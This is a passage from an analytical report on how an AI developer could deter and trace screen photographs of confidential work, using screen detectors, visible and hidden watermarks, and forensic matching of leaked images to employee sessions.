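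For an employer, the larger problem is that the system works only on phones that run its software. A thief can use a phone without it, or read the picture on the phone itself, because the system only blocks sharing. The detector might be more useful in the company's own email and chat, where it could catch an employee who carelessly sends a colleague a photograph of a confidential screen. At the measured error rate, it would also block about 18 of every 1,000 legitimate photographs.

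The idea of making cameras recognize screens predates this proposal. *ScreenAvoider* (Korayem, Templeman and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that finds computer screens in pictures from wearable cameras and controls who may see those pictures. It could help people who record their day avoid publishing their email by accident. A maker of camera glasses could build in something similar, but it would protect an employer only if every other maker did the same and no wearer could switch it off.

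## Visible watermarks that name the viewer

A visible watermark is readable text or a code that software draws over the screen to identify the user, session or device. It doesn't stop anyone from photographing the screen, but the photograph will usually include the mark. An employer might hope that the mark will deter people from photographing a screen that shows their own name and help the company trace a picture that leaks. Unlike a locker for phones, the mark works as well in an employee's home as in the office.

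### From login to photograph

When an engineer works through a remote desktop, her programs run on a computer in a data centre and her laptop only displays the picture.

1. She signs in at 9:14. The system now knows her account, her laptop and the machine that will run her session.
2. The watermark software builds the payload, the information that the mark carries. It might be her email address and the time, or a session number that means nothing to an outsider.
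3. The software turns the payload into a faint image, repeats it across the screen and blends it with whatever she opens.
4. The system logs the session number, the account, the machine and the start time.
5. Someone photographs the screen. The camera records the document and the mark as one image. An investigator who later obtains the picture can read the email address, or decode the session number and look it up.

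The process can fail as early as step 2. Citrix, which makes remote desktop software, has documented a conflict between its watermark and one of its single sign-on features. The software creates the watermark before it has the user's name, so the watermark shows the placeholder "CitrixRcgUser" instead. A company that turned on both features without checking the result would have watermarks that didn't identify the viewer.

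The payload also determines how much a photograph reveals about when it was taken. According to Citrix's *Session watermark policy settings*, the watermark's time field shows when the session began, so a photograph taken at any point in the engineer's day would show 9:14. Microsoft's watermark for Office documents can show the date and time on the viewer's device. Birch (2025), in the Microsoft announcement *General Availability*, says this tells administrators precisely when someone captured the information, though that depends on the device's clock being right.

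A company also has to choose between a name that anyone can read, such as an email address, and a code that only its own staff can look up, such as a session number. An email address reminds the engineer viewing the screen that a photo of it would identify her, and an investigator can read it without a log. But everyone else who sees a leaked photo can read it too, and a foreign intelligence service would learn the name of someone with access to the material. A session number avoids this, but staff need the log to match it to a viewer. If the company deletes session records after 90 days and the photo turns up after seven months, staff can no longer trace the number to anyone.

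If the engineer presents a document on a conference-room screen, the mark shows her address, so a photograph taken by anyone in the room would point to her. Online meeting software can draw a separate mark on each participant's screen, but any mark already in the presenter's shared picture will still name the presenter.

### What each type of watermark leaves uncovered

Software can draw the mark in several places, and each leaves something out.

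| Where the software draws the mark | What it covers | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop's operating system | Every program on that laptop | Other devices |
| Remote desktop | Every program in the session | Programs on the laptop itself, and connections by another route |
| Browser | Pages that match the company's rules | Code editors, terminals and other browsers |
| Document application | Documents with a particular label | Other file types and exported copies |

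An operating-system-level watermark covers the most, but the program that draws it runs on the employee's machine. Citrix argues in *A new option to protect your workspace* (2017) that a user could simply end such a program. Its own product adds the mark on the server, before the image is sent to the laptop, and ending the process that draws the mark also ends the session. Citrix was promoting that product, but its argument is sound for any laptop the employee controls. The argument is weaker for a managed laptop, where the employer can deny the employee permission to stop security software. Accops, another supplier, offers a watermark that can run on employees' devices as well as on virtual desktops. Administrators can choose which users and session types get the mark, so any they leave out have no watermark.

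For an AI developer, the most important question is which programs display its insights. Engineers usually read training code in an editor or a terminal, which a watermark in Word or a browser doesn't cover. A browser watermark would still cover experiment dashboards, internal wikis and code review pages, which contain a lot of valuable information in condensed form. To mark the code itself, a company would have to use a remote desktop, install watermark software on every laptop or move its engineers to a browser-based editor.

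### What the main products do

Azure Virtual Desktop, Microsoft's remote desktop service, covers the screen with QR codes. Microsoft's *Watermarking in Azure Virtual Desktop* explains that each code contains a number identifying the connection or, if the administrator prefers, the device. To trace a leaked picture, an administrator scans a code in it and searches the connection records for all or part of the number.

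The watermark is turned on at the computer that runs the session, but the software on the employee's device has to draw the codes, so Azure refuses connections from software that can't. Microsoft lists two exceptions that allow a connection without a watermark: RemoteApp, which shows a single program instead of a whole desktop, and the older Remote Desktop Connection program, when someone uses it to connect directly to the computer rather than through the service. A company that relies on the codes has to block both.

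Citrix's watermark is text that by default shows the user's name and the name of the machine that runs the session. Administrators can add network addresses, the connection time and a line of their own. Citrix's *Text-based session watermark* says that the feature "is not a security feature" and provides only "some level of deterrent". The mark doesn't appear when the session uses certain kinds of video compression, or when Windows support staff view the session remotely. It is also missing from Citrix's own session recordings and from screenshots that the remote computer takes with the Print Screen key. An employer therefore also has to block screenshots inside the session, or users can copy the page without the watermark and without a camera.

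Microsoft Purview, a set of tools for protecting documents, watermarks only files with sensitivity labels that an administrator has chosen, such as "Highly Confidential". When someone opens one of these files in Word, Excel or PowerPoint, Office draws that person's email address across every page. The address isn't stored in the file, so two colleagues who open the same document see different marks.

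Encryption makes the rule hard to ignore. According to Microsoft's *Restrict access to content by using sensitivity labels to apply encryption*, a version of Office that can't draw the mark generally can't open the document either. There are exceptions for the person who applied the label and for some situations that Office doesn't yet support. The mark stays on printed pages but disappears from exported copies, so Practical 365's *New Option to Deter Sharing of Confidential Documents*, an independent review of the 2024 preview, suggests withholding the right to export. The reviewer also found that the setting has no effect on email. In February 2025, Birch acknowledged that the watermark didn't work on PDFs and that Microsoft had not committed to any work on them. Two months later, Birch announced that the watermark would also work with labels that let employees choose who may open a file,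 which is useful for researchers who share drafts with a few colleagues.

Chrome's paid edition for businesses draws the mark on web pages. According to Google's *Display watermark on certain webpages*, an administrator lists addresses or site categories, and Chrome overlays matching pages with the word "Confidential" or the company's own text, plus a user or device number and the time. Google says the same rule can block screenshots and screen sharing, so software can't capture the page and a camera can capture it only with the mark. Microsoft's Edge browser has a similar watermark that also covers labelled PDFs, which fills one of Purview's gaps. But Microsoft warns that the mark appears only when a rule restricts what the user can do, such as copying or uploading, so a sensitivity label alone doesn't trigger it. The mark also doesn't yet cover the browser's sidebar.

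It is unclear whether any leading AI laboratory puts visible watermarks on its researchers' screens. A laboratory could easily buy a watermarking product, since these are widely available to large companies. Its staff would see the watermarks, so a single former employee could confirm whether the laboratory used them.

### How close together the marks have to be

A leaked picture may show only a few lines, so the spacing of the marks determines whether one of them is in it. Suppose a mark is 40 pixels high and a new one starts every 200 pixels down the screen. In the worst case, the top edge of the picture cuts off the first row of pixels of one mark. The next mark starts almost 200 pixels lower, and the picture has to continue for another 40 pixels to include all of it. The same reasoning applies to the width:

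guaranteed size = repeat distance + size of the mark

If the marks are 200 pixels wide and 40 high, and repeat every 400 pixels across the screen and every 200 down, a picture must cover at least 600 by 240 pixels to be certain of containing a whole mark. At 20 pixels per line, 240 pixels is 12 lines of code, and many secrets are shorter than that. To guarantee a whole mark in a picture of the same width but only five lines (100 pixels) high, the marks must repeat at least every 60 pixels down the screen. At that spacing, there is one line between rows of marks, and the marks cover 33 percent of the screen instead of 10 percent.

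A smaller mark works better. If it is 20 pixels high, it can repeat every 80 pixels, so that any five lines contain a whole mark, and occupy 12.5 percent of the screen. The text is then no bigger than the code around it, so it will be harder to read in a blurred photograph. Guaranteeing a whole mark in every line would take text 10 pixels high in rows with no gaps between them. Engineers would not put up with that, which is one reason to add a hidden watermark.

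Pictures below the guaranteed size may still contain a mark. If someone crops a picture at random, the chance that its height includes a whole mark is:

(height of the picture − height of the mark) ÷ repeat distance

For five lines and the original spacing, this is (100 − 40) ÷ 200, or 30 percent, if the picture is wide enough. The estimate holds only if the person taking the picture ignores the marks, because someone who noticed them could choose to leave them out.

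By default, each dot of Azure's QR code is 4 pixels wide, so a code 29 dots across, which is enough for a 36-character connection number, measures 116 pixels. The codes repeat every 371 pixels across the screen and every 209 pixels down it (3.2 and 1.8 times the code's width). A picture is therefore certain to contain a whole code only if it is at least 487 pixels wide and 325 pixels tall, or about 16 lines of text.

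The default layout in Citrix has five labels, one in the centre of the screen and one in each corner. A photograph of a paragraph or a function could easily miss all of them. Citrix also has a tiled layout that repeats the watermark text across the whole screen, and this is the better choice for a company worried about leaks of short insights.

### Angle, opacity and the choice of text or code

Many watermarks run diagonally. Code and prose run horizontally, so the eye can separate a slanted mark from the text beneath it, and someone who crops a few lines is more likely to include part of a mark. But the slant makes the mark taller. A 200-by-40-pixel mark tilted 30 degrees takes up about 193 by 135 pixels. At the original spacing, the picture height needed to guarantee a whole mark rises from 240 to 335 pixels, or almost 17 lines, and a five-line picture is too short to contain a whole mark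 at any spacing. A company that cares most about short extracts should keep its marks horizontal or make them much smaller.

Opacity sets how strongly the mark shows. Each pixel is a mixture of the page and the mark:

result = (1 − opacity) × page + opacity × mark

Citrix sets watermark opacity to 17 out of 100 by default. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a black mark at 17 percent darkens a white page from 255 to 212, which is easy to see. But many programmers prefer light text on a dark background. The same mark darkens a background of brightness 30 only to 25, a difference that a camera would probably not capture. A white mark would brighten that background to 68 but be invisible on a white page. A medium grey mark shows up on both, but faintly. A company should test its watermark on the colours its engineers actually use, both by eye and with a phone camera.

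The same test would help it choose between text and a QR code. A QR code can hold a long session number, and its spare information lets a scanner repair some damage, but the scanner has to distinguish the individual dots. If a messaging app shrinks a photograph of a 1,920-pixel-wide screen to 1,000 pixels wide, Azure's dots shrink from 4 pixels to about 2, close to the minimum that a scanner needs. Letters 20 pixels high would shrink to about 10, and a person could probably still read them. Half a QR code is usually unreadable, but text remains useful when part of it is missing, because the first six letters of an email address may leave only two or three candidates.

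Microsoft recommends that administrators try several opacity settings to find one that keeps the screen readable and lets the code scan, and that they leave the size and spacing unchanged. This is sensible for ordinary office work, where a leaked picture usually shows most of a page, but an AI developer that wants to protect five-line extracts also has to change the spacing.

### What the marks cost the people who work behind them

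Engineers may look at code for most of the day, and a missing minus sign or a comma mistaken for a full stop can change what a program does. A watermark that crosses these characters makes them harder to see, and it alters the colours that editors use to distinguish parts of a program.

Suppliers recognize that watermarks can distract users but don't seem to have measured the effect. Citrix's *Working with the text-based Session Watermark feature* says its designers tried not to distract users. Citrix also advises against showing more than two items of text, partly because drawing the mark uses computing resources. It warns that the feature significantly increases processor load and network traffic, and recommends it only for selected machines.

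If watermarks slowed 1,000 engineers by 1 percent, the company would lose the work of ten engineers. The 1 percent is only an illustration, but a company could measure its own figure by timing engineers as they find errors in code with and without the mark. It could also show the mark only on sensitive material. If engineers had such material open for 5 percent of their screen time, the loss would fall to the work of half an engineer. The browser and Office products already mark only certain pages or documents. A remote desktop usually marks everything in the session, so the company would need a separate session for sensitive work.

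Watermarking only selected pages shows an intruder or a disloyal employee which pages the company values most. Labels such as "highly restricted" already do this, so the added risk is small.

Staff may also resent the marks. Tony Redmond, who wrote Practical 365's review, recommends briefing people before they first see their address across a document, so that they don't take it as distrust. He would use the feature only for the most confidential files. A watermark gives researchers less reason to object than a live webcam does, because it collects no images of them or their homes.

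A visible mark is also useful even when nobody photographs the screen. Employees reading a page with "Confidential" written across it can see that they may not take its contents to their next job. If the company later sues, the mark is further evidence that it took reasonable measures to keep the page secret.

### Do visible watermarks deter people?

Citrix describes its visible watermark as a deterrent to people who use photographs and screen captures to steal data, Microsoft calls the Purview version a "visual deterrent", and Google Cloud says that a watermark can help prevent unauthorized sharing. None of these suppliers offers data. It is unclear whether anyone has run a field experiment comparing how often employees photograph screens with and without a watermark, so the case for deterrence rests on research about similar situations.

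The most relevant study is *Increasing Accountability Through User-Interface Design Artifacts* (Vance, Lowry and Eggett, 2015), which surveyed 318 employees of a large organization who routinely used a system full of sensitive records. The employees saw different versions of the system's screens. Some versions displayed the user's photograph, name and user ID. Others made it more obvious that someone was monitoring the user's activity or would evaluate it, or that other people were present. The researchers then measured how willing employees were to look at records without permission.

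All four kinds of reminder made people feel more accountable, and people who felt more accountable were less willing to break the rules. The study extended the same team's *Using Accountability to Reduce Access Policy Violations in Information Systems* (Vance, Lowry and Eggett, 2013), which had described the reminders in words instead of showing them on a screen. The participants in the newer study were real employees, and the first kind of reminder closely resembles a watermark. But the study measured intentions, and people tend to give respectable answers when a researcher asks whether they would break their employer's rules. It also concerned reading forbidden records, whereas an engineer who photographs her own screen is allowed to read what is on it.

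An older experiment, which the psychologist Edward Diener and his colleagues ran in Seattle in the 1970s, measured the behaviour of more than 1,300 trick-or-treaters. Vance and colleagues cite it for its finding that children on their own took less extra candy than children in groups. An adult asked some of the children for their names and addresses, told every child to take one piece of candy, and left the room while a hidden observer watched. Among children who came alone, about 21 percent of the anonymous ones stole, compared with about 8 percent of those who had given their names. In groups, the figures were 57 and 21 percent. Being identifiable cut theft by nearly two-thirds in both settings. However, children taking candy are very different from engineers handling trade secrets, and the children had given their names only moments earlier.

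Criminologists have tested warnings on computer intruders. For *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2014), Maimon, Alper and colleagues set up computers solely to be attacked, 86 in one experiment and 502 in another. Some of the computers showed a warning banner to anyone who broke in. The second experiment recorded 3,768 intrusions. The researchers found that the banner significantly shortened intruders' visits, though it didn't make them leave immediately or come back less often. On repeat visits, it shortened the stay less on computers with fast connections, which are more useful to an intruder.

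Shorter visits help when a thief needs hours to find and copy files, but they would do little to protect a page that someone can photograph in five seconds.

Two later experiments had mixed results. *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, a randomized trial at a large American university, tested a message about surveillance, which is closer to what a watermark conveys. Intruders who saw the message were less likely to type commands. The other experiment used 300 of a university's internet addresses and 16 combinations of conditions. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *David Maimon*, warning banners affected how intruders moved around the system and how they changed file permissions, but not everything else the researchers measured.

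The largest effect in this research comes from a different setting, a website that offered barely legal pornography. *Factsheet Situational Cybercrime Prevention* (2021), from the Dutch crime research institute NSCR, describes an experiment in which banners with a deterrent message halved visits to the site. Like a watermark, the banners reached people before they had done anything wrong, when they had nothing to lose by stopping. However, NSCR had only one such experiment to report.

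A watermark could be more effective with employees than with these intruders and web users, because an engineer's employer knows who she is, and she could lose her job and face a lawsuit. A stranger who breaks into a university computer can reasonably expect to remain anonymous, and the banner doesn't show his name.

Unlike a banner that appears once, a watermark stays on the screen all day, and people stop noticing things that never change. In 2015 a team that included Vance scanned people's brains while they looked at repeated security warnings, and found that the visual response fell sharply after the first exposure. People could stop noticing a watermark in the same way. An engineer about to photograph her screen has a reason to look at it afresh, but nobody knows whether she would notice the watermark then.

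The effect of a visible watermark probably depends on why the viewer wants the picture. Someone who photographs a formula to send to a colleague has little to gain, so seeing her own name may be enough to make her use an approved channel. Someone about to join a competitor has more to gain and may take the risk or write the formula down instead. A recruited spy will have expected the watermark. The marks are therefore likely to prevent more careless photographs than serious thefts.

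A company could at least partly test whether the watermark reduces screen photography by turning it on for half of its teams, chosen at random, and counting the photographs of screens that employees in each group post in the company's own chat over the next few months. This would measure carelessness, since a thief wouldn't post the pictures there, but it would be better evidence than any supplier has published.

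## Hidden watermarks that survive a photograph

A hidden watermark is a faint pattern that people do not normally notice but software can decode from a captured image. It can cover every line on the screen because it does not interfere with reading, so even a photograph of a few lines might identify the viewer. In laboratory tests, the best systems recover more than 99 percent of the watermark's bits from a photograph. But most of those tests watermarked everyday pictures and photographed them with a phone on a tripod, and nobody seems to have published a test on source code.

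### What a camera does to a faint pattern

Suppose a watermark makes each pixel slightly lighter or darker, by two steps on the brightness scale from 0 to 255. A screenshot can record those changes exactly. A photograph distorts them in several ways:

- Perspective turns the rectangular screen into a lopsided shape unless the phone is exactly parallel to it. Software then has to work out which part of the photograph corresponds to which part of the pattern.
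- Moiré adds wavy bands to the picture. If 100 columns of screen pixels fall on 95 columns of the sensor, the bands repeat every 19 columns. Moving the phone slightly changes the spacing.
- Glare brightens part of the picture, and the camera may respond by changing the exposure and colours of the whole photograph.
- Blur mixes neighbouring pixels. If the pattern alternates between lighter and darker from one pixel to the next, the changes cancel out.
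- Compression discards fine detail when the phone saves the photograph, and a messaging app may compress it again.

*Flexible Partial Screen shooting Watermarking with Provable Robustness* groups such distortions by whether they come from the surroundings, the camera or the photographer. Researchers can easily vary the lighting or the phone, but using a tripod removes most of the distortion a hurried employee would cause.

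A faint watermark can survive because it spreads each bit over many pixels. Researchers often hide 100 bits in an image of 400 by 400 pixels, which leaves 1,600 pixels for each bit. If random camera noise changes each pixel by about 20 steps, it hides a two-step signal in any single pixel. But averaging cancels most of the noise:

20 ÷ √1,600 = 0.5 steps

The signal is now four times as strong as the noise, and software would misread fewer than one bit in 10,000.

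A short extract gives the software fewer pixels to average. At 20 pixels per line, five lines of code are 100 pixels high, so a strip 400 pixels wide has only 400 pixels per bit, and the software would misread about 2 percent of the bits. With one line, it would misread about 19 percent. These estimates are optimistic because moiré bands and glare aren't random and don't average out. The estimates also assume that the watermark spreads every bit evenly over the image and that the software can line up the extract with the original pattern.

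### How a simulated camera trains the watermark

Since about 2019, researchers have mostly used neural networks to design the pattern. The standard method trains two networks together, with a simulated camera between them.

1. The first network, called the encoder, receives an image and a random string of bits. It produces a faint pattern and adds it to the image.
2. The simulated camera distorts the result with a random mixture of tilting, blur, colour changes, noise and compression.
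3. The second network, the decoder, tries to recover the bits from the distorted image.
4. The training program measures how many bits the decoder got wrong and how much the pattern changed the image. It adjusts both networks to reduce these two errors, then repeats the process with a new image and new bits.

A stronger pattern is easier to decode but also easier to see, so the two goals conflict. The camera has to be simulated because the training program needs to calculate how a small change in the pattern would have affected the decoder's errors, which it can do through a series of equations but not through a real phone.

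*StegaStamp* (2019), by Matthew Tancik, Ben Mildenhall and Ren Ng, made this approach well known. They wanted to hide web links in printed and displayed photographs that a phone could open without a visible QR code. Across 1,890 test captures, the decoder recovered 98.7 percent of the bits on average. When they trained it without simulated distortions, it did no better than chance on real captures. They took the test pictures in a dark room with a camera on a tripod and cropped them by hand. The pattern was sometimes visible in flat areas of an image, which is a serious drawback for a page of text.

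PIMoG, which Han Fang and colleagues published in 2022, adapted the method to screens. It simulates perspective, changes in lighting, moiré and random noise, according to *Collusion-Resistant Image-Agnostic Watermarking for Multi-Screen Shooting* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026). *Sim-to-Real* (2025) argues that such simulations leave out some of the distortion and treat its parts as independent of one another. In a real photograph, for instance, tilting the phone changes both the perspective and the moiré bands.

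### ScreenMark's pattern over the whole screen

StegaStamp's encoder has to process each image separately, which is awkward on a screen that changes whenever someone scrolls. *ScreenMark* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses one pattern for everything on the screen. Its software turns a 100-bit payload into a 512-by-512-pixel pattern, stretches or repeats it to fit, and displays it in a nearly transparent window that stays on top and lets mouse clicks through.

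The opacity is 5 out of 255. With a division by 255 that the paper's formula leaves out, each displayed pixel is:

result = (5 × pattern + 250 × page) ÷ 255

The pattern therefore contributes less than 2 percent of each pixel's value. On a white page, a black pixel in the pattern lowers the brightness from 255 to 250, while Citrix's visible watermark lowers it to 212 at its default setting. Liang and colleagues' image-quality scores imply that ScreenMark typically changes pixel values in pictures of screens by about two steps on the 0–255 scale, compared with ten for StegaStamp.

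ScreenMark also marks new content immediately. The four older methods in the comparison needed 15 to 25 milliseconds to mark a changed screen, and a program that took automatic screenshots could exploit that delay.

Its largest advantage over StegaStamp is in cropped images. This table shows bit accuracy on pictures of screens, which is the share of the watermark's bits that the decoder recovers correctly. Random guessing would score 50 percent. The first column is presumably the percentage of the image left after cropping, since accuracy falls as that percentage falls.

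| Share of image kept | StegaStamp (100 bits) | PIMoG (30 bits) | ScreenMark (100 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72.68% | 79.19% | 99.66% |
| 80% | 60.25% | 73.40% | 98.73% |
| 70% | 55.93% | 70.45% | 95.26% |

StegaStamp loses most of its accuracy when a tenth of the image is missing. The comparison favours ScreenMark because its training included cropped images. DWSF, a 2023 method designed to cope with cropping, stayed within two percentage points of ScreenMark in the same tests, though with a 30-bit payload.

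ScreenMark, however, is largely untested against cameras. Its real-world test used four screenshot programs, not photographs. Liang and colleagues randomly cropped the screenshots to 400 by 400 pixels, less than 8 percent of a standard high-definition screen, and report reading more than 94 percent of the watermark's bits correctly. That is encouraging for tracing cropped screenshots, though a crop that size can still show 20 lines of code. The training simulated cropping, resizing, blur, noise and compression, but not perspective or moiré, so the watermark could easily fail in a photograph.

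### Why bit accuracy is not identification

A decoder with a bit accuracy of 98 percent sounds as if it would identify the right person 98 percent of the time. If errors strike each bit independently, the chance that it gets all 100 bits right is much lower:

0.98^100 ≈ 0.13

Even at 99.9 percent accuracy per bit, one photograph in ten would contain an error. A company that used the decoded bits directly as an employee number could name the wrong person because of one wrong bit.

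Error correction adds check bits that let software find and repair mistakes. StegaStamp uses 56 bits for the message and 40 for checking, enough to repair five wrong bits out of 96, so the decoder must read about 95 percent of the bits in a photograph correctly. *Sticking Information in Plain Sight*, which describes hidden codes on printed stickers, uses the same split and recovered a message at 96 percent accuracy. If a decoder reads 98 percent of bits correctly on average and its errors are independent, this scheme recovers the message about 99 percent of the time. If the average falls to 95 percent, it succeeds only about 65 percent of the time, because many photographs then have more than five errors.

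The alternative is to compare the decoded bits with every code the company has issued and choose the closest. The company also needs a minimum score, because even a photograph with no watermark will have a closest match. Suppose it requires 80 matching bits out of 100. An unrelated code matches each bit with a probability of one half, so the chance that it reaches 80 is about 6 in 10 billion. For a company with 1,000 employees, the chance that any of their codes matches by accident is about 6 in 10 million. If camera errors reduced the decoder's accuracy to 90 percent, it would still reach the threshold 99.9 percent of the time. Lowering the threshold to 70 would raise the chance of an accidental match among the 1,000 employees to about 4 percent.

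These odds apply only if the codes are independent, which a company can ensure by generating them at random. If it instead wrote employee numbers from 1 to 1,000 in binary and filled the remaining places with zeros, any two codes would share at least 90 of their 100 bits, and a photograph of one employee's screen could match every employee's code.

The 13 percent figure also holds only if errors are independent, and real errors probably cluster in bad photographs. A decoder that read 96 of 100 photographs perfectly and guessed at the other four would also average 98 percent bit accuracy. It would be far more useful than one that made two errors in every photograph and couldn't correct them. A company choosing a watermark should ask how many photographs led to the right code, as well as the average bit accuracy.

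### Shared messages and forged marks

CoMSMark, the system that Chen and colleagues built, lets a company mark every screen with the same message, such as the company's name, while also identifying the individual screen. It combines a 100-bit message with one of 128 screen identities. The identity changes the appearance of the whole pattern, so the same message looks different on each screen. The decoder recovers the message and the identity separately.

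Chen and colleagues took photographs from 20, 30 and 40 centimetres and recovered at least 99.9 percent of the message's bits correctly. The older methods did almost as well under the same conditions, and the lowest, PIMoG, reached 98.4 percent. In two further tests, CoMSMark identified the right screen every time. With other combinations of phones and displays, it identified the right screen more than 96 percent of the time. The decoder always picks one of its 128 screens, but an employer would want it to allow an "unknown" result. A company with 1,000 employees would also need more than 128 identities, though it could put a personal code in the 100-bit message.

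CoMSMark is mainly designed to resist collusion, in which someone combines several marked copies to weaken, remove or forge a watermark. If many screens carry the same message, their watermark patterns usually share a component. Someone who collects enough pictures can estimate it and use it to damage the marks or to make an unmarked image look marked.

Chen and colleagues tested forgery with pictures from up to 100 screens. A high score is bad here because it means the decoder accepts the forged message.

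| Method | Bit accuracy of forged marks, 100 copies |
|---|---|
| PIMoG | 99.30% |
| RIHOOP (2020) | 93.03% |
| StegaStamp | 75.60% |
| CoMSMark | 53–56% at every number of copies tested |

Under the 80-bit rule, almost every PIMoG or RIHOOP forgery would count as genuine. Nearly one in five StegaStamp forgeries would too, if errors are independent, but almost no CoMSMark forgeries would. FPSMark, an earlier method from the same research group, resisted forgery about as well as CoMSMark. But collusion reduced the readability of FPSMark's genuine marks almost to chance, while CoMSMark's remained about 90 percent readable. With 100 copies, the quality scores imply that forgery typically changed the image by about 16 brightness steps, which a careful viewer would probably notice on a plain page.

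The experiment used a message shared across screens, so it doesn't show that someone could forge a chosen employee's code. If each employee has an independent random code, pictures from different people's screens have less in common. But pictures from one employee's screen all carry the same code, so someone with a large collection of them might be able to forge it in a similar way. A new code for each session would limit how many pictures share a code. Forgery is one way a watermark could lead an employer to the wrong person.

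### NiMark and the limits of an unaltered image

*NiMark* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the conflict between strength and visibility by leaving the image unaltered. The software extracts features from the picture and combines them with a message to make a key, which the owner stores. Reading the message requires both the key and a photograph of the picture.

The combination uses an operation called XOR, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. In a simplified example, the picture's features are 1011 and the message is 0110:

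1011 XOR 0110 = 1101 (the key)

1011 XOR 1101 = 0110 (the message again)

Suppose a second employee views the same picture and the company gives her the message 0011. Her key is 1000. A photograph of either employee's screen has the features 1011, so each employee's key produces that employee's message. Investigators can't tell which key to use because both employees saw identical pixels.

NiMark can therefore help an owner show that a photograph depicts a particular picture, but it can't identify who was looking at the picture. It works well for its intended purpose. At 30 centimetres, only 0.46 percent of the bits were wrong, or about five in a 1,024-bit message. The error rate stayed below 1.3 percent at horizontal angles of up to 60 degrees. When Wu and colleagues combined a key with the wrong picture, about half the bits were wrong, so the key alone reveals almost nothing.

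### Tests on text

A faint pattern is hard to see in the textures of a photograph, such as grass and hair. The same pattern looks like a stain on a page of text because the page is mostly plain background.

Ge, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *A Screen-Shooting Resilient Document Image Watermarking Scheme using Deep Neural Network*, trained a neural network to watermark documents, using 100,000 English and 100,000 Chinese document images. They penalized changes to the characters more heavily than changes to the background, which roughly halved the changes to the characters. They tested the watermark on 100 documents in each language, with a 100-bit payload.

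Bit accuracy was at least 97 percent at distances from 15 to 95 centimetres, at angles of up to 65 degrees, and on every combination of five phones and five displays. These are the best published results for an employer's purposes, but the tests used still images of documents, not a working screen.

The test also shows why results on natural images can mislead. A 2018 method that finds the marked area by looking for distinctive textures achieved less than 74 percent accuracy on documents at every distance. StegaStamp remained readable, with a bit accuracy between 92 and 99.6 percent, but its image-quality score on English documents implies a typical change of 20 brightness steps, which is too visible for a hidden watermark.

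Even the specialized method left "clear traces" in its first version. Ge and colleagues reduced them by training with a strong pattern and displaying a weaker one. At the weakest setting, the typical change on English documents fell from about five steps to less than two. Bit accuracy on those documents also fell, to between 92.8 and 98.9 percent depending on distance and angle. A nearest-match search could easily tolerate 92.8 percent accuracy, but StegaStamp's error correction would fail on most photographs at that level.

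*CoreMark* (2025) leaves the background unmarked and hides bits by making the strokes of characters slightly thicker or thinner. It reports tests on screenshots and on pages that were printed and then scanned. Recovering the bits from a photograph could be harder, because the strokes of small text on a screen may be only one or two pixels wide and blur can hide the difference.

A decoder trained on black text on white pages might also fail to recognize the pattern behind source code if the code is coloured text on a dark background or a short function that leaves most of the window empty.

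### From the tripod to the office

Results for the same method vary widely even when the camera is on a tripod. The following figures are the shares of bits that StegaStamp and PIMoG got wrong at 30 centimetres in three papers that share several authors.

| Test | StegaStamp errors | PIMoG errors |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 0.14% | 1.60% |
| Wu and colleagues | 1.13% | 6.94% |
| *Sim-to-Real* | 4.6% | 3.3% |

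StegaStamp's error rate varies by a factor of more than 30 across the tests, and the ranking of the two methods reverses in the third. The researchers used different devices and settings, so the results could all be correct, but an employer can't assume that a single paper's accuracy figure will hold on its own monitors. *TIACam* (2026), which proposes a rival method, also reports that StegaStamp and PIMoG perform substantially worse when different phones photograph different monitors.

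Office photographs are likely to be worse than any of these. Chen and colleagues triggered the phone by Bluetooth to avoid touching it, whereas an employee would hold it and might move. Except when comparing devices, their experiments used 100 test images, one phone and one laptop. A phone held far enough back to capture a whole monitor records fewer camera pixels for each screen pixel, and Ge and colleagues measured their lowest accuracy at the longest distances.

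The decoder also has to find where the pattern begins. StegaStamp's test captures were already cropped to the marked image, so the decoder had a clear frame. A photograph of five lines in the middle of an editor has no such frame, and the decoder might have to try many positions and sizes. Each attempt is another chance to match an employee by accident. With 1,000 employees, making 10,000 attempts instead of one could raise the chance of an accidental match at 80 bits from 6 in 10 million to as much as 6 in 1,000.

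## From a leaked image to a named person

A watermark decoder produces a code, and the company still has to connect that code to a person. An investigation of a leaked screen photograph has six steps:

1. Obtain a copy of the image.
2. Preserve it, along with any logs that could explain it.
3. Read the visible mark or decode the hidden one.
4. Match the result to a session in the company's records.
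5. Test other explanations for the match.
6. Decide what the evidence supports.

### Getting hold of the image

A company can't use a watermark to trace a leak until it sees the photograph, and whether it does depends mostly on who receives the photograph. In late 2025 the security company CrowdStrike dismissed an employee who had given a hacking group pictures of his screen. The group posted them on its public Telegram channel, according to Digimarc's *Seven Real-World Stories of Image-Based Insider Leaks Across Industries*. In sales material for its hidden watermarks, Digimarc describes tracing as starting when "a leaked screen image is discovered".

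A journalist might publish a photograph or send it to the company for comment, but might also keep it and publish only a description. A competitor or a foreign state has good reason to keep the photograph private. The company would then see it only by luck, for example through a police search or a defector. Undercover work occasionally helps. Digimarc describes an investigator who posed as a broker of stolen data and made contact with a credit union employee who was selling customers' account information.

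A company can trace only the photographs it sees, so an AI developer that installs watermarks to catch spies should expect to identify mainly people who leak to journalists. Suppose the developer eventually sees 80 percent of the photographs that employees send to the press, but only 2 percent of those they send to competitors and states. If employees send 100 to each group, the developer can try to trace 80 press leaks and two thefts. Even if theft were ten times as common as leaking to the press, four out of five traceable photographs would be press leaks. These percentages are invented, but the real gap is probably large.

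### Preserving, decoding and matching

The best copy of a photograph is the file the phone created. It has the full resolution and may record the time and phone model. Messaging apps often shrink photographs and remove this information, so investigators should ask for the original if they can. They should keep one copy untouched, note where it came from and work on duplicates. They also need to immediately stop the automatic deletion of session, network and door-badge logs.

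Cropping or editing a photograph can remove the mark, and retyping the text always does. A photograph without a readable mark therefore clears nobody.

If the mark is readable, investigators have to decide which codes to compare it with. Digimarc describes a technology company that is preparing to mark about 150,000 sessions a day, or 55 million a year. If each session had a random 100-bit code and investigators accepted any code that matched the photograph in at least 80 bits, a search through a full year of sessions would have about a 3 percent chance of matching an unrelated one. If they searched only 400 sessions that had displayed the leaked page, the chance would be less than one in 4 million.

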